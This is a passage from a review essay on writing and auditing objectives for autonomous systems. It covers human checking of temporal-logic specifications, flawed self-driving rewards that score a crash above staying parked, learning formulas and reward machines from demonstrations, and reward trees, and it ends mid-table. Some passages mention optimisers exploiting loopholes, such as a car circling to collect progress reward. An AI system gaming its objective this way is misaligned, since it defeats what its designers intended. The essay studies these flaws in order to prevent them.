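*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer teaching tool, a tutor that draws on the catalogued misconceptions. Another, *Tempus fugit* (2026), is a game in which players learn the logic as they complete levels. Both teach what formulas mean, but an auditor also has to work out what a formula would allow, even when she fully understands its meaning.

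In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to train that skill directly, with 55 participants and a simpler game. To win, a single agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. The only possible answers were "valid" and "invalid", so guessing would give 50 per cent. Some participants had to draw three paths that met the specification and won before they could answer "valid", or one that met it and lost before they could answer "invalid". For one group of these participants, software checked that each path met the specification.

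| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, even though drawing examples took people nearly twice as long. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. Correct examples could also mislead people. When a specification was invalid, those who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that met it. They had found ways to win while meeting the specification and concluded that meeting it guaranteed a win.

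One participant described a better approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues propose that software could help by showing people paths that barely meet a specification. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, rather than asking them to approve a single one, to counteract the tendency to approve. They also wonder whether auditors and lawyers, who look for ways around rules for a living, would check specifications better than logicians.

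In both experiments, most participants were new to the task, the game was artificial, and those who approved a bad specification lost only the small payment for a correct answer. A professional who knows the system may do better. But checking may be harder in practice, because the specifications were much simpler than a working robot would need and "winning" was a clearer goal than most people have.

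### Asking how an objective scores a case

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines reward functions that can be read without knowledge of logic. They come from 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. Most of the designers who explained their process had started from a weighted sum of terms such as progress and collisions. Knox and his colleagues devised eight checks for such rewards and studied ten of the papers in detail, often by writing to the researchers.

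| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a style of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 papers did this, for example by penalising lane changes |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
| Has a trained system found a loophole? | No catastrophic ones, but one car kept to the centre of a racetrack at the expense of a better line |
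| Is something missing? | No count; a reward that ignores passenger comfort may produce jerky driving |
| Does it count something twice? | No count; a collision penalty and a repair bill both cover damage to the car |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 groups that described their process had done so |
| Is the published description complete? | 9 of 10 papers left out part of the reward or of the task's settings |

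The second check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. Suppose a reward function gives 10 points per kilometre and deducts 40 for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway gains 50 points and loses 40, for a total of 10. The parked car gets 0, so the function gives the crash a higher score. Of the nine published reward functions that allowed this calculation, seven also gave the crash a higher score.

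Raising the penalty to 200 fixes this case, because the crash now scores −150. The third check asks how much risk the corrected reward would accept. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

A successful trip scores 100, so the equation becomes $0 = 100p - 150(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.6$. Driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as fewer than four trips in ten end in a crash. At that rate, ten trips cover 80 kilometres and include four crashes, or one every 20 kilometres. The penalty would have to be 10 million points for driving to have the higher expected reward only when the car crashes less than once per million kilometres.

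Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be held to real-world standards.

Designers have a reason to use small penalties, because a car that cannot yet drive will correctly learn from a huge penalty that it should not move, and it will never get the practice it needs. Knox and his colleagues answer that a designer can start with a car that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training. The true objective then stays fixed while the temporary one helps the car learn.

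Both checks need only a description of the reward and some arithmetic. They would be much harder to run on a neural reward model, which might need complete camera images of a crash to score it. Researchers published the driving rewards with the flaws still in them even though the rewards were easy to audit, so a readable objective evidently does not ensure that anyone checks it. Readers of nine of the ten papers could not have checked everything anyway, because those papers did not fully report other details that affect a trip's score, such as when an episode ends and how long a time step lasts.

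Checking an objective against specific cases can reveal an omission only if a case includes what was left out. Comparing a crash with a parked car, for example, won't show that an objective ignores passenger comfort. Sorting the objective's terms into categories makes such an omission easier to notice than it is in the formula, because the comfort category will be empty. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the terms of newer driving rewards into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules, and listed nine publications that left out comfort. They also found that the simplest kind of collision penalty treats a slow bump and a fast collision with a pedestrian alike, and that some measures of progress reward a car for driving away from its destination. They call for a standard way to validate rewards.

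Software can also choose the cases. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a learner that keeps a list of formulas consistent with a user's answers so far, then shows the user a sequence of events that one formula accepts and another rejects. In the paper's example, a robot picks up and delivers objects. One formula requires a delivery after every pickup, and another also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The learner shows the user the sequence pickup, pickup, deliver, which only the first formula accepts. When the user rejects it, the learner discards the first formula.

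In tests with a simulated user, the learner found all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate, using fewer than seven questions on average beyond ten initial examples. An auditor could use the same method to check a finished objective against its closest rivals. She would only have to judge one sequence at a time, which the temporal logic experts found comparatively easy. But the method is guaranteed to find the true objective only if it is in the class of formulas being searched, and the questions use only that class's vocabulary. If the user also minds how roughly the robot handles a glass, no sequence of pickups and deliveries will show that. The auditor would have a better chance of noticing the omission if she watched a video of the robot at work.

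### Watching what optimisation produces

All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and his co-authors wrote a reward, trained a car on it, watched how the car drove and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. The designers would have seen and removed any spectacular loopholes, which probably explains why the published rewards contained none.

Watching a system act is a good way to find omissions because its behaviour includes things the objective does not mention. A passenger will notice that a ride is jerky even if nobody has thought about comfort. She will also notice behaviour she would never have thought to ask about, such as the car driving in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly.

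However, a designer who watches the system sees only the situations in which it runs. A car that has learned to drive competently may never have to choose between crashing and staying parked, so its designers could watch it for a long time without learning that its reward ranks crashing above staying parked. Knox and his co-authors also warn that a reward tuned in one setting may fail in another, and may suit only the learning algorithm used during tuning.

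The strength of the optimisation also matters. Knox and his co-authors suspect that designers usually train for longer after settling on a reward than while tuning it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, things improved at first and the harm came later, so anyone who watched only the early part would approve the objective. People can avoid real harm by watching a simulation instead, but they won't see that a robot ignores babies if the simulated house has no baby in it.

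Bad behaviour also has more than one possible cause. A car may crash because its reward favours crashing or because it has not learned to drive. Knox and his co-authors suggest taking a recorded trip, changing it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and comparing the two scores. If the original trip scores higher, the reward is probably at fault. With a readable objective, the auditor can also see which term produced the difference.

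### What a proof leaves to a person

A computer could answer every question in the capture-the-flag experiments without error, because the grid, the rules and the definition of winning are all precise. Software can search for a plan that meets the specification but loses, or prove that none exists. Hurley and colleagues knew that winning was easy to define formally, and used it as a stand-in for aims that are not, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists".

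Proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, whose proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. He expected language models to greatly reduce this work, because a small, reliable checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can then try again.

Claude, a language model, has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the proof code Claude wrote for the project at a billion lines.

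The guarantees from formal verification cover only 239 test programs built from the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within those limits, the programs do not crash, misuse memory or fail the checks that programmers wrote into them. Keles remains optimistic about verification but notes that verified systems can still have bugs, because people mean many different things by "verified".

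"Does not crash" is a convenient property to check because nearly everyone wants it of nearly every program. Objectives have no such widely shared property. Someone has to state what a good household route is before a computer can check for one, and a person who forgot the nursery when designing the objective may well forget it again when writing the property to prove. Kleppmann predicted that the difficulty would move from proving properties to knowing whether they are the ones people care about. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) find that the difficulty now lies in specifications and in the choice of model and assumptions.

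Once someone has stated a property, proving it is far more thorough than testing cases. The driving reward that gives 10 points per kilometre and deducts 200 for a crash passed the second check on a 10-kilometre trip. If an auditor uses a computer to try to prove that a crash never scores higher than staying parked, it will find a counterexample. On a 50-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway gains 250 points and loses 200, so it scores 50 points more than the parked car. The same kind of tool can check a programmatic policy, but it cannot detect that passengers are uncomfortable unless someone has defined comfort.

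Besides helping with the proof, language models can translate formulas into ordinary language, write formal properties from a person's description, and produce the borderline cases that Hurley and her co-authors recommend. Tolmach and Klaus describe how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code used a couple of short prompts to have a model formalise a piece of software, and got 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet establish that the code is correct.

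Translation is the least promising of these uses on its own. People who read English versions of the capture-the-flag specifications were not significantly more accurate, and a fluent explanation may make readers more inclined to approve, though Kleppmann thinks the subtleties translation may lose are a manageable risk. A language model is likely to be more useful for suggesting what an objective leaves out. If someone shows it the household robot's formula and a floor plan, its suggestions may well include the nursery, because they are not limited to the formula's vocabulary. Neither experiment on signal temporal logic gave participants a language model, so the results do not show how much this would help.

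The owner still has to decide which suggestions matter to her, how long a detour to accept for a sleeping baby, and whether the computer's definition of "nursery" includes the room where the baby naps in the afternoon. She will probably decide better if the software shows her two routes to choose between than if it shows her a formula to check.

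## Temporal logic formulas and automata

The experimenters wrote the capture-the-flag formulas themselves, but a learner can also infer a formula from demonstrations. Its hypothesis class is then a set of formulas or a set of small automata, machines that keep track of what has happened so far. Both suit objectives that depend on order and history, such as collecting something before delivering it. They are much worse at representing preferences that come in degrees.

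### One task as a formula and as a machine

Suppose the household robot has to pick up laundry in the bedroom and take it to the washing machine without entering the nursery. In linear temporal logic, a designer can write this as

$$G\,\neg\text{nursery} \;\wedge\; F\,\text{washer} \;\wedge\; (\neg\text{washer}\; U\; \text{laundry})$$

Each word is a proposition that is true or false at every step: the robot is in the nursery, is at the washing machine, or is picking up the laundry. The symbol $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and". The other three symbols are temporal operators, which *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) defines in the usual way. $G$ ("always") and $F$ ("eventually") work as in the capture-the-flag formulas, but without time limits. $U$ ("until") requires the left side to stay true until the right side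 becomes true.

A trip from the hall to the bedroom, back to the hall and on to the washing machine satisfies all three parts. A trip from the hall to the washing machine, then to the bedroom and back to the washing machine breaks the "until" part, because the robot first arrives without laundry. A reward of 1 for every arrival at the washing machine would give the second trip twice the reward of the first. But a robot that drops the laundry in the hall can still satisfy the formula, because the vocabulary has no proposition for carrying laundry.

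A reward machine for the same task needs four states:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laundry yet | Robot picks up the laundry | Laundry collected | 0 |
| No laundry yet | Robot enters the nursery or reaches the washing machine | Failed | 0 |
| Laundry collected | Robot reaches the washing machine | Done | 1 |
| Laundry collected | Robot enters the nursery | Failed | 0 |

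Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged, and the task ends when the machine reaches "done" or "failed". The machine gives a reward of 1 for exactly the trips that satisfy the formula. With a discount factor below 1, early deliveries are also worth more than late ones, whereas the formula doesn't distinguish between them. The designer can change the rewards too, for example by replacing failure in the nursery with a penalty of 5. A deterministic finite automaton is a simpler machine that gives no rewards and only accepts or rejects the finished trip.

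### Scoring a formula against random behaviour

A learner that only looked for a formula consistent with the demonstrations could return "the robot is in the nursery or it is not", which is true of every trip. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues avoid this by comparing the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random. Their method scores each formula in four steps.

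1. Find $p$, the share of the demonstrations that satisfy the formula.
2. Find $q$, the probability that an agent choosing its actions at random would satisfy it in the same environment.
3. Assume that the demonstrator satisfies the formula with probability $p$ and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A demonstration that satisfies the formula is then $p/q$ times as probable as it would be under random action, and one that violates it is $(1-p)/(1-q)$ times as probable.
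4. Multiply these factors over all $n$ demonstrations.

If $p$ is at least $q$, the result is

$$\text{score} = \exp\left(n\left[p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]\right)$$

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between the two success rates. If $p$ is below $q$, the method rejects the formula. Without this rule, a formula and its negation would always score the same.

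With five demonstrations, the scores come out like this:

| Formula | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True of every trip | 5 of 5 | 100% | 1 |
| Easy to satisfy | 5 of 5 | 50% | 32 |
| Hard to satisfy | 5 of 5 | 1% | 10 billion |
| Hard to satisfy, with one lapse | 4 of 5 | 1% | about 8 million |

A demanding formula that the demonstrator broke once can therefore easily rank above an undemanding one that she always satisfied, so the method tolerates mistakes in the demonstrations.

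Calculating $q$ is the slow part, so the search is designed to do it rarely. If a stricter formula accepts the same demonstrations as a more permissive one, it has the lower $q$ and scores at least as high. The learner therefore starts with the strictest formulas and works towards more permissive ones. It calculates $q$ only for a formula that accepts more demonstrations than its stricter neighbours.

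The same preference for strictness means the class has to be small. Every demonstration satisfies the rule "make one of these five exact trips", and random actions would almost never satisfy it, so it would score higher than any sensible formula. All formulas in the class start out equally probable, so the learner is kept from returning such a rule only because the grammar excludes it.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and his co-authors tested the method on a robot in a grid with coloured tiles for lava, water, drying and recharging. The robot already had a formula requiring it to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. A person gave five demonstrations to convey one more rule, not to recharge while wet. The learner had 930 candidates, calculated $q$ for 172 of them, and finished in about 95 seconds. It returned the missing rule exactly: whenever the robot is recharging and has ever been in water, it has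 not touched water since it last visited a drying tile. The experiment had only this one target rule, which was among the candidates.

The learner could then join the new rule to the old one with "and", and any robot that satisfies the combined rule obeys both. Adding two numerical rewards does not guarantee this, because the robot's behaviour depends on their relative sizes and on the discount factor. The same paper shows that a learned reward can be fragile even for one rule. A standard method of inverse reinforcement learning produced a reward that led the robot around the lava to a recharging tile. When the experimenters removed one recharging tile, the same reward led the robot through the lava.

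Kasenberg and Scheutz had earlier also compared demonstrations with random behaviour, but they measure how badly a trajectory violates a formula by counting the steps that would have to be deleted for the rest to satisfy it, with later steps counting for less. Their search combines and mutates formulas, keeping those that best balance explaining the demonstrations well with being short.

In one of Kasenberg and Scheutz's tests, a robot's actual objective was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The search found this formula but never returned it in 20 runs, because "the room is always eventually clean" is shorter and scored better. They say the simpler formulas arguably describe the behaviour better, since they produce identical trips. The trips are identical in the test room, but in a house where someone else might clean the room, a robot with the shorter objective could wait for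 them to do it. The slower version of the method took about nine hours on this 77-state problem.

### Templates and guided search

Fixing the overall shape of the formula also keeps the class manageable. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) uses a template with three parts: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually happen, and pairs of subtasks that must happen in a certain order. The laundry formula fits this template. The learner only has to decide which items belong in each part.

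Before seeing any demonstrations, the learner gives each possible condition and subtask an 80 per cent chance of being in the formula. Shah and colleagues tried three assumptions about the ordering: all subtasks form a single sequence, they form several independent sequences, or they branch like a tree. Each demonstration that satisfies a formula doubles that formula's probability once for every requirement in it, relative to a formula with no requirements. Strict formulas therefore become relatively more probable as demonstrations that satisfy them accumulate, as they do in the comparison with random action, but this learner needs no model of the environment. The designers set the penalty so that one demonstration that violates a formula would cancel about four that satisfy it.

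Six people gave 71 demonstrations of laying a dinner table with up to eight pieces. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece and put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. Shah and colleagues measured the similarity between the learned and true formulas as the number of requirements they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. This similarity exceeded 90 per cent. When the learner assumed independent sequences, the true formula was always among its five most probable candidates.

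When it assumed a tree, it added a rule that the fork goes down before the spoon. The demonstrators had broken this rule in only four of the 71 trials, too few to outweigh the other 67. A robot that follows the extra rule still lays the table correctly. But if someone used the formula to check other people's work, it would reject tables laid in an acceptable order.

The assumption about order can also exclude the true objective. In one simulated task, some subtasks had a fixed order and others did not, so the researchers could not use the version that puts all subtasks in a single sequence. On their simulated tasks, the learner took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. A competing method, which learns its own numerical propositions, had not finished after 24 hours when allowed five clauses.

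*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) does not use a template. Its method, DISS, searches the infinitely many deterministic finite automata over a given set of labels. In the paper's example, wind pushes a robot into water, and the robot goes to a drying tile before heading for a recharging tile. The learner starts with only the requirements that the robot avoid lava and recharge.

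1. It guesses a small automaton that agrees with its labelled examples. At first it has no examples, so it might guess "avoid lava and recharge".
2. It works out how a demonstrator with that objective would probably act, and finds where the demonstration is surprising. Here the detour to the drying tile is surprising.
3. It looks for a path whose label it could change to make the demonstration less surprising. Going straight from the water to the recharging tile counts as a success under the current guess. If it were a failure, the detour would make sense.
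4. It adds that path to its examples as a failure and guesses again.

The search favours small automata that make the demonstrations likely, and it occasionally returns to an earlier candidate in case it has gone in the wrong direction. With one incomplete demonstration and the existing rules about lava and recharging, DISS found a probable automaton within six guesses. With two complete demonstrations and no existing rules, it also learned that the robot must dry off before it recharges. The two searches took about six and nine minutes. Listing automata in order of size, smallest first, took about 14 and 10 minutes and found less probable ones.

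Both learned automata still differ from the true one in places, largely because the grid and a limit of 15 steps gave no evidence about those cases. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that a learner cannot discover a rule about avoiding something if it is absent from the environment where the demonstrations take place. One or two demonstrations were enough here partly because the vocabulary had only four colours, all relevant to the task.

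### Questions, faulty recordings and missing labels

Work from 2026 relaxes some of these conditions. Roy and Huang's learner has a person judge sequences that satisfy one formula but not another, and it keeps every consistent formula in memory. This makes the search reliable but limits it to short formulas. Raising the maximum size from eight to nine symbols increased the number of formulas from about 5 million to 31 million, and one search then took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The laundry formula has nine symbols by the same count.

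The learner must also compare its best formula with every remaining rival. When it did, it succeeded in all 80 runs in simulated environments. When it stopped after finding no useful question among three rivals, it succeeded in only 40 to 64 runs, depending on which rivals it considered first. Random testing caught few of the failures, with 60 sequences exposing only 3 of 135 wrong formulas and 300 exposing only 21. The formulas it missed disagreed with the correct one on at most 0.2 per cent of random behaviour. But a robot that optimises such a formula does not behave randomly, so it may encounter the difference much more often.

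Users can also give the learner hints in ordinary language, such as "every pickup needs a delivery". Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16 per cent. Incorrect hints did no harm when the learner used them only to decide which formulas to consider first. When it used them to narrow the search, success fell to 54–74 per cent, because a wrong hint can accidentally create class misspecification by excluding the right formula while leaving others that fit the answers so far.

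Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, deal with faulty recordings. If a sensor wrongly places the robot in the nursery for one step of an acceptable trip, a learner that fits the recording exactly will discard "never enter the nursery". Their learner considers every trip that differs from the recording in at most $k$ true-or-false entries, and looks for a formula that fits at least one of them. A recording with 20 steps and five propositions gives 101 possible trips if $k$ is 1, and 5,051 if $k$ is 2. In their tests, the method came closer to the true formulas than existing methods did. However, someone has to choose $k$, and if it is too high, the learner can treat a real visit to the nursery as a sensor fault.

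All these methods require someone to define propositions such as "water" or "laundry" first. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) try to learn the propositions together with the reward machine. Suppose the robot sometimes heads from the hall to the bedroom and sometimes to the washing machine, depending on where it has been. The two histories must have left its reward machine in different states. A solver searches for a way to label places and a reward machine using those labels that together explain every such difference.

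Shehab and colleagues prove that the learner never needs histories longer than $|S|u^2$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of states in the environment and $u$ is the maximum number of states in the machine. With 25 environment states and at most three machine states, the limit is 225 steps. There are far too many histories of that length to examine them all, so they also developed a version that queries particular histories. The theory assumes that the learner is given the probability that the robot takes each action after each history, but in practice the learner would have to estimate these probabilities from examples.

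The methods still need a good deal from the designer:

| Method | Vocabulary | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and Scheutz | All propositions given | Model of the environment |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2017 | Four tile colours given | Model of the environment, small grammar |
| Shah and colleagues | All propositions given, sorted into possible conditions and subtasks | Template |
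| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2021 | Four tile colours given | Model of the environment for planning |
| Roy and Huang | All propositions given | Correct answers, approximate size of the formula |
| Fahim and colleagues | All propositions given | Acceptable and unacceptable trips, limit on recording errors |
| Shehab and colleagues | Learned from places visited | Model of the environment, limit on machine states |

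Even learned labels have to come from something the robot records. If it records only its position, no labelling of places can represent whether the baby is asleep. The labels also have no names, so anyone reading the automaton has to work out that label 2, say, covers the squares around the washing machine, and may get this wrong.

### What formulas and rewards can each express

Even with a perfect vocabulary, formulas cannot express every objective that rewards can. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. For each pair, it determines whether one can reproduce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. An ordinary reward, which depends only on the latest step, ranks policies by their expected discounted return,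 while a formula ranks them by the probability that it comes true. The paper shows that each can produce rankings that the other cannot.

The formula "never enter the nursery" has no time limit. If a robot's policy enters the nursery with probability $\varepsilon$ each day, the formula is certain to be true when $\varepsilon = 0$. When $\varepsilon$ is even slightly above 0, the formula is certain to be false, because the robot will eventually enter the nursery. Ranking policies by their probability of satisfying the formula therefore puts $\varepsilon = 0$ first and all the others equal.

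No ordinary reward can produce this ranking, because the expected return changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$. For example, a penalty of 1 per visit gives a return of $-\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. To rank all the policies with $\varepsilon$ above 0 equally, the reward would have to give them all the same return, and by continuity the policy with $\varepsilon = 0$ would have that return too. Reward machines have the same limitation.

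Few people would want this ranking, since it ranks one visit in a thousand years no higher than a visit every day. The difference disappears if the robot only has to stay out of the nursery for 100 days, because the probability of success is then $(1-\varepsilon)^{100}$, which changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$.

The reverse case, in which a reward expresses a ranking that a formula cannot, is more ordinary. Suppose three policies always deliver the laundry in 10, 20 and 30 minutes respectively. A reward of −1 per minute ranks them from fastest to slowest. A formula is either true or false of each delivery, so at least two of the three must tie. "Eventually delivered" ranks all three equal, and "delivered within 15 minutes" ranks the first above the other two, which tie.

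Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a yes-or-no formula cannot express "run as fast as possible", but noted that chance can sometimes make up for this. If the robot has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each minute, the three policies succeed with probabilities of about 90, 82 and 74 per cent, so the fastest policy is now the most likely to satisfy "eventually delivered". But the size of its advantage depends on how often the robot breaks down, not on how much the person minds waiting.

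### Weighing one good against another

A yes-or-no formula also cannot trade one good for another. In the carpet example, crossing the nursery had a cost of 5 for the person, so she would accept a detour of 4 to avoid it but not a detour of 6. "Never enter the nursery" requires the detour however long it is, and a formula that does not mention the nursery allows every crossing. The designer could add a numerical proposition such as "the total cost is below 10", but someone would have to work out the cost formula first, and the proposition would still treat routes with costs of 4 and 9 as equally good.

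This limitation matters most when the robot cannot satisfy every requirement. Suppose a leak has closed the hall, and the only way to the washing machine is through the nursery. Every trip now violates the laundry formula, so the formula does not rank a quick crossing above an afternoon in the nursery. Kasenberg and Scheutz count the steps that would have to be deleted to satisfy the formula, which favours the quick crossing but does not determine whether doing the laundry is worth waking the baby.

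Signal temporal logic can also measure the margin by which a trip meets or misses each requirement. If the robot has to stay at least 3 metres from the cot but gets as close as 1 metre, the margin is −2. When "and" joins several requirements, the overall margin is the smallest individual margin. Weighted signal temporal logic gives each requirement a weight for its importance. In one version, the weights add up to 1, and the score is the smallest result after multiplying each negative margin by its requirement's weight $w$ and each positive margin by $1-w$.

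In the house with the leak, the robot can cross the nursery now or wait for the hall to reopen. It should stay at least 3 metres from the cot and deliver the laundry within 10 minutes.

| Plan | Distance margin | Time margin | Unweighted score | Score with weights of 0.8 for distance and 0.2 for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross now | −2 metres | 4 minutes | −2 | −1.6 |
| Wait | 3 metres | −3 minutes | −3 | −0.6 |

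Without weights the robot crosses the nursery, and with them it waits. The formula can now express which requirement should give way.

Weighted formulas are harder to read than unweighted ones. In English, both tell the robot to stay 3 metres from the cot and deliver within 10 minutes. They differ only in their numbers, whose effect depends on the units. If the designer measures time in seconds, waiting scores −36 and the robot crosses the nursery again, although the weights have not changed. A reader also has to remember that only the worst-scoring requirement counts. If the robot is already too close to the cot, arriving even earlier does not improve its score. People struggled with the capture-the-flag formulas even though those had no weights.

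A reward machine can make the same kind of trade-off with addition, which is easier to follow. It might give 10 points for a delivery and deduct 5 for entering the nursery. It can also express everything an ordinary reward can, because a machine with one state is an ordinary reward. But it may need many states if it must track many facts about the past. Three independent yes-or-no facts require eight states, and ten require 1,024, which is too many for anyone to read through.

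### Neural networks that score one step at a time

Using a neural network as the reward model does not by itself remove these limits, even though a network can compute far more complicated functions than a person could write down. Subramani and colleagues point out that reward models in much of the earlier work, including the one that taught a simulated robot to do backflips, output a number for each step. The system then adds these numbers up, which rules out some quite simple preferences however large the network is.

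Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two corridors, A and B, and passes people on the left or the right in each. Its owner doesn't mind which side it chooses, as long as it is the same in both corridors. If the reward depends only on the current corridor and the side, then keeping left in both must earn more than keeping left in A and right in B, so left must earn more than right in B. But keeping right in both must also earn more than keeping right in A and left in B, so right must earn more than left in B. No pair of numbers meets both conditions, whether a person or a network chose them. Subramani and colleagues adapt an earlier proof of this kind to several of their 17 formalisms.

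The formula $G\,\text{left} \vee G\,\text{right}$, where $\vee$ means "or", expresses the preference exactly. So does a reward machine that stores the last side and deducts a point for each change. A network could also represent it if its input included the previous corridor, but the designer would have to know to include it.

Designers could instead train a network to score whole trajectories. This would cover the corridor example, but it still could not express some objectives. Suppose someone wants the laundry delivered with a probability of at least 50 per cent and does not care how much higher the probability is. If a trip with a delivery scores $a$ and a trip without one scores $b$, a policy that delivers with probability $p$ has an expected score of $b + p(a-b)$. This score is linear in $p$, so it cannot rise until $p$ reaches 50 per cent and then stay flat.

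Unlike the preference for a consistent side, such an objective violates the standard axioms of rational choice, and some people would say nobody should have it. A few of the 17 formalisms can express nearly everything the others can, including objectives like the 50 per cent threshold, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that optimising them is generally impractical.

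## Decision trees and rule lists as rewards

A reward tree assigns a number to each step by testing conditions on that step, such as whether the robot is in the nursery or whether its speed is above half a metre per second, until it reaches a leaf that holds the reward. Unlike a yes-or-no formula, it can therefore represent degrees of preference. It can also represent a reward that changes abruptly at a threshold, which a weighted sum cannot. However, like any reward that scores one step at a time, it cannot express a preference for a robot always passing people on the same side.

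### From comparisons to a tree

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) showed how to learn such a tree from comparisons between trajectories, and *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refined the method. Developers usually train a network by making small changes to its parameters that improve the fit. This does not work for an ordinary tree, because a small change to a threshold usually moves no trajectory steps to a different leaf. The learner therefore builds the tree in four stages.

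Suppose the household robot makes three trips of ten steps each. It spends no steps in the nursery on trip 1, two on trip 2 and eight on trip 3. Its owner prefers trip 1 to trip 2, and prefers both to trip 3.

The learner first estimates a return for each whole trip, ignoring what happened along the way. It picks the returns that make the owner's choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose these are 20, 10 and 0.

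Next it spreads these returns over the leaves. The reward in leaf $l$ is

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,(g_i / T_i)}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

where $g_i$ is the estimated return of trip $i$, $T_i$ is its length and $n_{il}$ is the number of steps it spends in the leaf. In other words, the learner divides each trip's return equally among its steps, then averages over all the steps in the leaf. Here the three trips earn 2, 1 and 0 per step. If the tree has one leaf for the nursery and one for everywhere else, the nursery leaf contains two steps worth 1 and eight worth 0, for an average of 0.2. The other leaf contains ten steps worth 2, eight worth 1 and two worth 0, for an average of 1.4. This is a crude way to assign credit. Trip 2 spent eight steps outside the nursery, and they lower the reward for being outside although nothing was wrong with them. But Bewley and Lecue found that it held up better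 than several more sophisticated rules.

The third stage chooses the tree's questions. It starts with a single leaf, which gives all three trips the same return and so predicts none of the owner's choices. The learner tries every question that compares one feature with one threshold, and adds the one that results in the fewest wrong predictions. A question about the nursery predicts all three choices correctly, with returns of 14, 11.6 and 4.4. The original version instead chose the question that made the returns within each leaf most alike, which is quicker to compute but only loosely related to predicting choices. The tree stops growing when no single question reduces the number of wrong predictions, or when it reaches 100 leaves.

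In the last stage, the learner prunes the tree. It removes one question at a time, always the one that improves the predictions least, until a single leaf remains. Of all the trees in this sequence, it keeps the one that best balances few wrong predictions against few leaves.

### Three flying tasks

Bewley and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a simulated jet. In Follow, the jet has to turn round and fly in formation with an aircraft moving in a straight line. In Chase, it has to stay at a safe altitude while pursuing an aircraft that turns at random. In Land, it approaches a runway. The researchers consulted aerospace engineers to draw up a vocabulary of 30 features, such as distance, altitude and roll angle.

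A program made the comparisons in place of a pilot. It always chose the flight with the higher return under the true objective, a reward that the researchers had written. After each flight, the program compared it with some earlier ones, the learner grew a new tree from scratch, and the agent used that tree to plan its next flight. Each run used 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights, and the researchers repeated each run ten times.

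They measured regret as a ratio. An agent scores 0 if it does as well on the true reward as an agent that optimises the true reward directly, and 1 if it does no better than random flying. These are the medians:

| Task | True reward | Neural network | Tree grown to predict choices | Tree grown the original way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Weighted sum of three features | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
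| Chase | Three graded terms and an altitude limit | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
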